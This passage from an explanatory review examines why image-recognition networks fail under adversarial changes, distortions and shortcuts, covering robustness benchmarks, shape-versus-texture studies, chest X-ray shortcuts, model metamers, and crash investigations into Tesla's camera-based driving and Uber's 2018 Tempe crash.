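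With noise of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 99% of the copies labelled "dog", $R$ is about 0.58. An adversary who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph equally would reach that distance at 2.7 brightness steps per value, well below the 8 steps usually allowed. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the limit would be 0.4 of a step. Stronger noise extends the guarantee if the network still labels as many of the copies "dog", but it also hides more of the object.

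The guarantee is only that the answer won't change, not that it is correct. It also gives little protection against a sticker, which changes a few pixels so much that the total change easily exceeds the distance the guarantee covers.

### The best results so far

The main RobustBench test uses CIFAR-10 photographs and a budget of 8/255. This table shows the most robust network from each year in the project's list as of May 2026.

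| Year | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs mostly rose along with accuracy under attack, so on this test the defence now reduces ordinary accuracy less than it used to. But the project's list has no entries from 2025 or 2026. Bunzel gives a higher record of 75.28%, for a network called MeanSparse, which is listed at 73.10%. The listed figure is probably lower because someone found a better attack on MeanSparse than AutoAttack.

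The 2024 record belongs to Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know how much further larger networks and more data could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, and fitted formulas to the results. For training images as good as real ones, the main formula is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss under attack, $N$ the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow, but $E$ stays. It corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%.

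Getting close to that limit would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The record network took a little over $10^{21}$. The estimate is very uncertain because it goes so far beyond the measurements, and all the networks had the same basic convolutional design. The formulas were still useful at smaller scales. They indicated that the previous record network was too large for its amount of data, and a network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, beat it by about one percentage point.

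### Altered images that no longer show the object

A limit of 90% would be puzzling if every altered image still clearly showed its original object. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether this was so for the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team labelled the altered images and then the originals, and GPT-4 labelled the altered ones.

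The three people correctly identified an average of about 64% of the altered images. If they would also have been right on all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The researchers called an altered image valid if at least two of the four observers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some showed no clear object, and in 39% of them most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One altered horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people. The usual assumption that a small change leaves the true label intact is wrong for these images, and a network's answer to them shouldn't be counted as an error.

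| | All 10,000 images | Without the invalid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The invalid images make networks look less accurate than they are. But removing them raises the scores of both networks and people by about 6 points, so the gap stays at 17 points.

The human figure could be too high or too low. It comes from a very small sample of three people from the research team, who might have made mistakes on the images they were not shown. They also got some of the unaltered photographs wrong, which by a rough calculation accounts for at least 30% of their errors. In Ho-Phuoc's larger test, people correctly identified only about 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so the small size of the images is part of the problem. The adversary also designed the changes to mislead the network rather than the people.

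Some changes did mislead people, which is partly a sign of progress. To mislead a well-defended network, an adversary sometimes has to add features that people also see. Salvatore and colleagues found something similar in the images they had made from random noise. The images made for ordinary networks, and for one that was right on 43% of images under attack, still looked like noise. For a network that was right on 71%, some looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but people could not recognise the images made for most of its other labels.

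### More accurate models

Networks might also become harder to mislead simply by getting better at recognition. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, looking for the smallest change to each photograph that altered a network's answer. Misleading the more accurate networks generally took larger changes, with a rank correlation of 0.70. The most accurate network, a large vision transformer, tolerated about as much change as some adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and was about 22% more accurate than they were.

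This may overstate the improvement. The attack took only three steps, so a stronger one might have found smaller changes. Some newer networks also take larger images, so the same change per pixel gives a larger straight-line distance. But the correlation was just as strong when the researchers measured the largest change to any single pixel value, which does not add up over pixels.

Linsley and colleagues measured the size of the changes but didn't show them to anyone, so it is less clear whether people would notice them. They also compared the locations of the changes with maps of the parts that people find useful for recognition, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. The more accurate a network was, the less its changes matched those parts, with a correlation of −0.53. A person might therefore see the changes but dismiss them as noise in the background.

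Networks can be trained to be sensitive to the same parts of an image as people. In one study, the changes needed to mislead networks were larger after this training and fell more on the object itself. A ResNet-50 trained this way tolerated about 60% as much change as an adversarially trained one, but was 14% more accurate on ordinary photographs.

In the test by Bartoldson and colleagues, the vision-language model GPT-4 was right on 44% of the altered images, compared with 64% for people, although the adversary had designed the changes to mislead a different network. This comparison is rough. GPT-4 is several generations old, and it did not label the unaltered images, so part of the difference may come from the images' tiny size rather than the changes.

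Training CLIP on images and text did not solve the problem either. Salvatore and colleagues got it to match noise images to a description, and these images varied in more than 135,000 directions, slightly more than the noise images for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

Adversarial training would take a lot of compute for models of this size, since it multiplies the compute needed for each training step. Letting a model reason for longer takes less, but Saxena and colleagues found that it did not make up for image distortion in two Qwen models. Longer reasoning may be even less able to correct for an adversarial change, because it has to start from a description of the image that the change has already pushed towards the wrong object.

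## Why do networks fail where people do not?

Networks probably fail for several reasons. They may rely too much on texture and local detail, or on cues that happen to predict the labels in their training images. They also learn from sharper and less varied images than people see, and most of them lack the brain's feedback connections. Researchers can test each explanation by removing the supposed cause and checking whether the failures stop. So far, some failures have remained after every such change.

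### Texture and local detail

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's shape and the texture of its fur, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which of the two a network used. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated shape from texture with the cue-conflict test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). A program repainted photographs of objects with textures from other objects, giving, for example, a cat with the wrinkled skin of an elephant. People and networks chose among 16 everyday names, and the researchers told people there was no right or wrong answer. All four networks had recognised the original objects and textures, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the networks' choices.

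Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the shape:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{answers matching the shape}}{\text{answers matching the shape or the texture}}$$

Ten people had an average shape bias of 95.9%, while ResNet-50 had 22.1% and the other three networks had between 17% and 43%. Shape bias counts only the answers that match an image's shape or its texture. If a network saw cat shapes with elephant texture and answered "cat" ten times, "elephant" five times and something else 85 times, its shape bias would be 67%, even though it recognised very little. Many of the repainted images were hard for both people and networks.

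In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the textures of other objects, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. VGG-19's first answer matched the shape for five, the texture for four and neither for the other 31. The network used shape somewhat for manufactured objects but almost not at all for animals.

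In another experiment, Baker and colleagues disrupted the overall shape of objects but kept the small details of their outlines. People's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they instead changed the small details and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty but the networks failed. The networks therefore seemed to use pieces of an outline but not the way the pieces fit together.

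*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original reading of the cue-conflict test for three reasons. The textures also contained colours and recognisable parts of objects. They covered the background as well as the object, so they filled more of the image. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. The results from the 40 silhouettes fit the point about the background, since VGG-19 rarely named the texture when the texture covered only the object. But in that experiment VGG-19 was choosing among 1,000 labels instead of 16.

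Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time. They cut photographs into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each and chose from a list of written names. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept.

| Observer | 3 by 3 pieces shuffled | 6 by 6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
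|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost most of its accuracy when images were cut into small pieces and shuffled. A network that relied only on texture should have stayed accurate, because each piece keeps its texture. The researchers concluded that networks like ResNet-50 with basic training depend mainly on local shape, the shape of an object's parts.

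The experiment does not rule out a role for texture. The team found that smoothing left about half of the texture in place, and ResNet-50 still lost 20% of its accuracy while people lost 2%. Shuffling smaller pieces also destroys more of the overall arrangement, so the 6 by 6 shuffle affects more than local shape. The two tests also measure different things, because a network can prefer texture when it conflicts with shape and still manage fairly well without it. All three groups found that older convolutional networks depend on local detail more than people do, and they mainly disagree about whether to call that detail texture.

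To reduce this dependence on texture, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet's training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The network also got better at recognising almost every kind of distorted image they tested, but not blurred ones. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both original and repainted photographs brought it back to 74.6%. This mixed training lowered the mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%, so most of the errors on distorted images remained.

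The greater use of shape may not have caused even this improvement. Burgert and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Mummadi and others in which repainting made networks more robust independently of shape bias. Repainting may help simply because it makes the training images more varied.

A network's shape bias can also be a poor guide to how well it recognises shapes. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested networks on scenes whose contents are arranged to form a larger shape. A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs identified only 14.3% of the larger shapes, and an ordinary ResNet-50 identified 8.7%. GPT-4o identified 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2%, although the researchers had told them to look for a hidden shape. These two vision-language models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better.

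Most networks still score low on the cue-conflict test itself. Lu and colleagues give a typical shape bias of 20% to 40%, compared with about 90% for four-year-old children. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports similar texture bias in ordinary networks, networks designed to resemble the visual system, and networks that replace convolution with attention, the mechanism in vision transformers.

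### Shortcuts

Texture may be one example of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training images but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners. It had learned to tell the shapes apart by position, a rule that fit every training image.

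Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network can learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Animals can also learn unintended cues. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

Chest X-rays are the clearest example because researchers could measure the shortcut and then remove it. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained convolutional networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% showed signs of pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They then tested the networks on new X-rays from both places and from a group of hospitals in Indiana.

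They measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gives 1. The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on those from Indiana.

Much of the high score inside the training hospitals could come from identifying where an X-ray was taken. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. Within a single place this ranking is useless, and there the network's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Another network, trained to identify the source of an X-ray, was right on more than 99.9% of those from these two places. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most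 other parts of the X-ray also revealed the source.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each place. Overall, 5% of the patients in each set had pneumonia, but the share with pneumonia at each place varied from set to set.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
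|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the gap between the training hospitals and Indiana almost disappeared. The network's score at the training hospitals fell because it could no longer gain from recognising the source. Its AUC in Indiana was highest with equal rates, but that improvement is uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

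Removing the shortcut therefore removed the gap, but the researchers had to know what the shortcut was. Other shortcuts are harder to find or balance. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Such a network is of little use for undiagnosed patients. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without.

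Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same problem in MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, by training simple classifiers on the output of its layers. The gap was much smaller, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They still see signs of a shortcut, because in the later layers the classifiers' confidence differed between X-rays with and without drains. This is fairly weak evidence, partly because some of the drain labels were wrong. A program had produced the labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and three of the five images the researchers inspected had a drain the program had missed.

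*RoentMod* (2025) describes a different test, in which a program added signs of one disease to healthy chest X-rays. In every model tested, this also changed the predicted probability of other diseases. For example, adding signs of fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia. Such diseases may occur together in the training data, or the program may have altered more of the image than intended.

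A shortcut is a convincing explanation for a failure on unfamiliar images only when someone identifies the cue and shows that controlling it changes the result, as in the pneumonia experiment. Without that evidence, one can blame a shortcut for almost any such failure after the fact. Nobody has done this test for most failures on everyday photographs.

### Blurred images and infant vision

People see many blurred images, because vision is coarse away from the centre of gaze and the eye can focus at only one distance at a time. The photographs in ImageNet are mostly sharp. To test whether this difference matters, Jang and Tong trained eight convolutional networks on a mixture of sharp and blurred photographs (*Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, 2024). In the stronger version, four-fifths of the images were blurred, some heavily.

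When trained with strong blur, the networks followed shape in more than 60% of their decisions on the cue-conflict images. Blur training also improved accuracy on 14 of 19 kinds of distortion, including several kinds of noise not used in training. This contrasts with the earlier finding that training on one kind of noise barely helps with another. A likely reason is that blur removes fine detail, so the networks have to learn coarser patterns that also survive noise and compression.

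Training on strongly blurred images did not help networks with fog, snow, frost or low contrast, and it gave little protection from adversarial changes. Under one attack that made only very small changes to the images, average accuracy rose only from 13.6% to 19.6%. Lack of experience with blur can therefore explain part of the difference between people and networks, but not the networks' difficulty with bad weather.

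Lu and colleagues went further and imitated how human vision develops from birth to the age of 25. At the start of training, images were blurred, nearly colourless and missing their fainter patterns. They gradually became normal as the simulated age increased. To imitate low sensitivity to contrast, a program split each image into patterns ranging from coarse to fine and deleted those weaker than a threshold:

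$$T = \frac{\beta\,P_{\max}\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image and $t$ is the simulated age in months. $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1, estimated from studies of people. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much the program deletes and how quickly that amount declines. When $C_t$ reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the program keeps the whole image.

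A ResNet-50 trained normally on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and was right on 63.0% of ordinary test photographs. One version of the new training raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. Another raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the most extreme version reached a shape bias of 90%. That version, trained on ImageNet, identified 36.2% of the larger shapes in the scenes described earlier, more than any other model tested.

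Contrast mattered much more than blur. In separate tests, the contrast changes alone raised shape bias from 34% to 73%, blur alone raised it to 41%, and all three changes together raised it to 85%. Jang and Tong had found a large effect from blur alone, probably because they used blurred images until the end of training. They note that networks trained on images that gradually become sharper first learn to recognise blurred objects and then lose that ability. *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans* also compares several ways of training with blurred images, and its networks became more like people at recognising blurred objects.

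The developmental training also made networks about twice as accurate under strong noise, blur and simulated bad weather, and raised their accuracy under a strong adversarial attack from 11% to 39%. Few other changes reduce several failures at once.

But these results are weak evidence that people see well because they saw poorly as infants. Lu and colleagues chose $\beta$, $\lambda$ and the speed of development by trying many combinations and comparing shape bias and accuracy, so measurements of infants only partly determined the training. Deleting faint patterns may work mainly because it removes texture. Some evidence also comes from children born with cataracts, who can have lasting difficulty recognising how parts are arranged even after surgery, but these children missed much more than an ordinary period of blurred vision.

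### Processing time and feedback

People recognise rotated objects far better with unlimited time than with 40 milliseconds. Feedback in the brain could explain this, and researchers can test part of this idea by adding feedback to networks.

Jang and Tong compared CORnet-S, in which several stages process their own output again, with two networks that have no such feedback. One had as many layers as CORnet-S, and the other had enough extra layers to match the number of processing steps CORnet-S performs with feedback. After blur training, CORnet-S and the deeper network were about equally robust and had about the same shape bias, and both gained more than the shallower network. The additional processing seems to have helped, but feedback had no advantage over adding layers.

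CORnet-S is a limited test of the idea, because its feedback stays within each stage, whereas the brain also has connections from later areas back to earlier ones. It also repeats its steps a fixed number of times, while a person can look longer at a harder image.

Some human advantages don't seem to need much feedback. In the cue-conflict test, people saw each image briefly, followed by a mask intended to limit feedback, and still almost always chose the shape. Feedback more plausibly explains people's success with unusual poses and minimal patches, which improves with time, than their preference for shape.

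### More and more varied training data

Larger training sets have closed much of the gap between networks and people on distorted images, and models trained on images and text have closed most of it on unfamiliar photographs. CLIP, one of these models, also nearly matched people in the table of removed cues. These changes in training have removed more failures on photographs than any other change, and they don't require anyone to know in advance which cue is causing the failures.

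The training images also affect which cues a network uses. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on different kinds of image, it relied most on shape for everyday photographs, more on colour for medical images and more on texture for satellite images.

However, more data can introduce a new shortcut. Adding NIH X-rays to the Mount Sinai training data allowed a network to gain from recognising the hospital, which it could not do when all of its examples came from the same one. The combined network still did better in Indiana than the networks trained at a single place, with an AUC of 0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756, though the small number of pneumonia cases makes this difference uncertain. The extra data may well have made the network more useful while making its score at the training hospitals more misleading.

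### Images that only a network recognises

Even networks trained on large datasets can treat an image that looks like noise as equivalent to a photograph. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a search for such images. Metamers are physically different things that look the same to an observer, such as pure yellow light and a suitable mixture of red and green light. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a particular photograph.

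To make one, a program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step until the activity in a chosen layer of the network matches the activity that the photograph produced. The later layers depend only on that layer's output, so they match too, and the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people should recognise the same object in both.

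Metamers differ from a photograph in ways that are obvious to people but make almost no difference to the network, which makes them the reverse of adversarial examples. When people chose among 16 names for metamers from ten image networks, they did well with those from early layers, which still look much like the photograph. They did little better than guessing with those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise.

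Feather and colleagues then tested several of the proposed remedies:

| Change to the network or its training | Effect on metamers from late layers |
|---|---|
| Training on repainted photographs | No clear improvement |
| Much larger training sets | Still mostly unrecognisable |
| Training without labels | Still mostly unrecognisable |
| Adding random noise to training images | Much less improvement than adversarial training |
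| Adversarial training | Clearly more recognisable, but less so than photographs |

Texture bias and a shortage of data therefore can't fully explain the difference. Robustness to distortions doesn't explain it either, because it had no clear relationship with how well people recognised a network's metamers. Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

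Nobody can make metamers for an individual person in the same way, because that would require measuring and calculating brain activity in far more detail than is now possible. People might also turn out to have individual peculiarities, but Feather and colleagues argue that these are not inevitable in a system that recognises objects, because adversarial training greatly reduced them in networks. The search for metamers also starts from noise and may not find typical examples. When the researchers biased the search towards smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than photographs.

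### Networks as models of human vision

Scientists disagree about whether networks with these failures can still be good models of how people see. Those who think they can mainly point to how well the networks predict brain activity. Jang and Tong describe convolutional networks trained to recognise objects as the best current models for predicting responses in the visual cortex. Blur training improved the predictions for areas V1 and V2 in monkeys, but not for the later areas V4 and inferotemporal cortex. On this view, unrealistic training images cause part of the mismatch between networks and people, and better training can reduce it.

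Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They distinguish a tool, which helps scientists do research, from a model, which represents a theory of what they are studying. Networks are already excellent tools. For example, scientists can use them to find out how much can be learned from images alone, whether or not the brain learns it the same way.

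A good model should predict what people do, including which individual images they get wrong, and help explain why. Networks are poor explanations because their answers depend on millions of connections that nobody can yet interpret well. But Wichmann and Geirhos acknowledge that this may be unavoidable, since the brain may be too complex for any simple model to predict well what people do.

A network's success at predicting brain activity is also limited evidence that it works like the brain. In a common test, researchers fit a formula that converts the network's activity into the response of each neuron. The formula can use only part of that activity, so a network can score well even if much of what it does has no counterpart in the brain. Feather and colleagues found that networks with similar scores on such tests could differ greatly in how recognisable their metamers were to people.

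## Have these failures occurred outside the laboratory?

These failures have occurred outside the laboratory, but rarely on their own. In a system that relies on cameras, the image may show too little, the program may fail to recognise what the image does show, the program may respond badly to what it has recognised, or the person in charge may not step in. Crash investigators can often establish whether a driver was paying attention, but outsiders find it much harder to tell whether the camera or the recognition failed, because companies seldom publish the camera's images.

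### Teslas in glare, fog and dust

The best-documented recent case concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. Tesla began switching from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021.

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. KQED reports that Tesla had disclosed the crashes under an order that covers all carmakers. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), the last stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the paper that opened this stage, covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and lists nine crashes, with one death and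 one injury. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

The alleged defect is in software that Tesla added when it dropped radar. The software should detect when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver, but NHTSA suspects that it fails to do so. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind. In the paper that closed the preliminary stage, NHTSA wrote that in each of these further crashes FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

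The camera image and the warning both failed in these crashes. It is unclear whether recognition also failed. Showing people the recordings from the car's cameras could help answer this. If people could see the vehicle ahead, the image contained enough information and the program failed to recognize the vehicle. If they couldn't, better recognition would not have helped. NHTSA has published no such test, and laboratory results don't answer the question. The best networks of 2021 were more accurate than people on low-contrast images, but training on blurred images did not improve networks' accuracy in fog.

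The one death was in Arizona in November 2023. According to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, 71-year-old Johna Story got out of her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y using FSD then hit her at high speed. Carscoops reports that video from the car shows direct sunlight obscuring the road. Glare had apparently caused the earlier crashes too, so a person might also have missed what the network missed. But a driver who can't see can slow down, and neither FSD nor the person behind the wheel did so in time. Story's daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the case ended in a settlement with undisclosed terms.

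### Tesla's response

Tesla began working on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the Arizona crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In April 2025 Tesla also announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on the cameras. The idea is to use the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail lost in processing, but not detail from parts of the sensor overwhelmed by sunlight or from anything hidden behind a cloud of dust.

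A year later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the company "did change the cameras some months ago" and that the regulator's papers referred to older vehicles, according to MarketBeat. Transport Topics instead reports that Tesla changed the cameras on older vehicles. If MarketBeat's account is right, owners of older vehicles may still have the old cameras. NHTSA's investigation includes cars up to the 2026 model year.

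NHTSA asked Tesla for much more detail in July 2026. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) contains 24 requests, one of which concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had already handed over the document during the preliminary stage, and NHTSA now wanted everything behind it, including emails, test records and an explanation of how it relates to design changes. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) wrongly describes this as a demand for the document itself.

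NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system. Its contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence. The title could refer to a few incidents in which radar detected something that the cameras missed, or to a general argument for keeping radar.

Answers to other NHTSA requests would do more to show what failed. The agency asked for the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the software takes to detect poor visibility and then to alert the driver. An alert one second before a crash is almost useless, because a driver needs a second or more to react and a car at 70 miles per hour travels about 31 metres every second.

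The software that checks the cameras' view is apparently a trained classifier too, since NHTSA asked how many of the images used to train it show fog, glare or dust. It may therefore have the same weaknesses as the recognition software.

Tesla's replies are mostly not public. Its answer to one set of follow-up questions has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). The answers to the July 2026 letter were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", to 23 September. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have published those answers, closed the investigation or announced a recall.

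### Drivers as the last safeguard

FSD depends on the driver to notice when the cameras can't see. NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. It has asked about a 2024 update in which Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound.

NHTSA also asked Tesla whether 15 public statements and videos were accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, a user asked about texting while driving, and Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A driver who believes such statements has less reason to watch the road in fog, which is when FSD most needs supervision.

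Getting drivers to supervise the car was already a known problem with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system. A 2021 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that Tesla drivers looked away from the road more often with Autopilot on, according to CNN. For years, Tesla judged whether drivers were engaged by the force of their hands on the wheel. But when NHTSA investigated Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles, it found that drivers had their hands on the wheel in the last second before impact in 37 of the 43 crashes with detailed data. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a December 2023 recall of every Tesla model with Autopilot, after Tesla concluded that the system's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances.

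A better warning would help only if someone could take over the driving. According to Newsday, Tesla was preparing in March 2026 to introduce a car without a steering wheel or pedals.

### Braking for obstacles that are not there

Teslas have also braked when the road was clear. NHTSA spent more than four years investigating this in an estimated 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, and closed the case on 29 June 2026. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the agency and Tesla had received about 25,900 reports, not counting duplicates. In a typical report, a car on a fast road slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, although the driver saw nothing ahead in the lane.

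Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, so the software may have mistaken shadows for obstacles. That would be a failure to recognize what is in a clear image. NHTSA didn't establish this, but it found that some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

Nobody crashed. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator, so human supervision worked. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated danger was low, and noted that closing it did not rule out a defect.

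False alarms are also relevant to the crashes in fog, because reducing them can make a system miss more real obstacles. Suppose a car passes 10,000 harmless shadows for every stopped vehicle in its lane. If the software mistakes one shadow in 1,000 for an obstacle, it will brake wrongly ten times for every stopped vehicle. Engineers can set the software to brake only on stronger evidence, but the evidence of a vehicle in fog or glare is weak. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla what it had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether the software had missed more real hazards as a result.

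Teslas have also missed real obstacles at low speed. The Actually Smart Summon feature lets owners move a car across a car park with a phone app, but some cars failed to detect posts or parked vehicles (Carrier Management, 2025). Some users said they had too little time to stop the car. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million cars, with no injuries.

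### Failures in cars with radar or lidar

Cars with sensors besides cameras have had fatal crashes too, and the public knows much more about what caused some of them. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into the side of a truck turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car had both a camera and radar. Tesla said at the time that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky, and people still cite the crash as an example of a camera failing.

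The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, concluded instead in its 2017 report that Tesla had not designed the system to detect vehicles crossing the car's path. The system might therefore have missed the truck whatever the sky looked like. Musk also said that the radar ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. The car driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip and had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

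Ford's BlueCruise also uses radar. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*, NHTSA began investigating it after two fatal crashes in 2024 and found that it could falsely detect stationary objects at longer distances.

The clearest case of a car detecting someone and still hitting her happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In its 2019 report, the NTSB used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

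Radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 110 metres away. Hard braking from its speed of about 44 miles per hour takes roughly 30 metres. But the program labelled her first as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the program discarded her earlier positions and began predicting her path from scratch. It therefore never recognised that she was steadily crossing the road. It also never labelled her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for pedestrians away from a crossing.

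The program identified a collision risk only 1.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent false alarms, which used up most of that time. The person supervising the car had been looking at a phone until about a second before the crash. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

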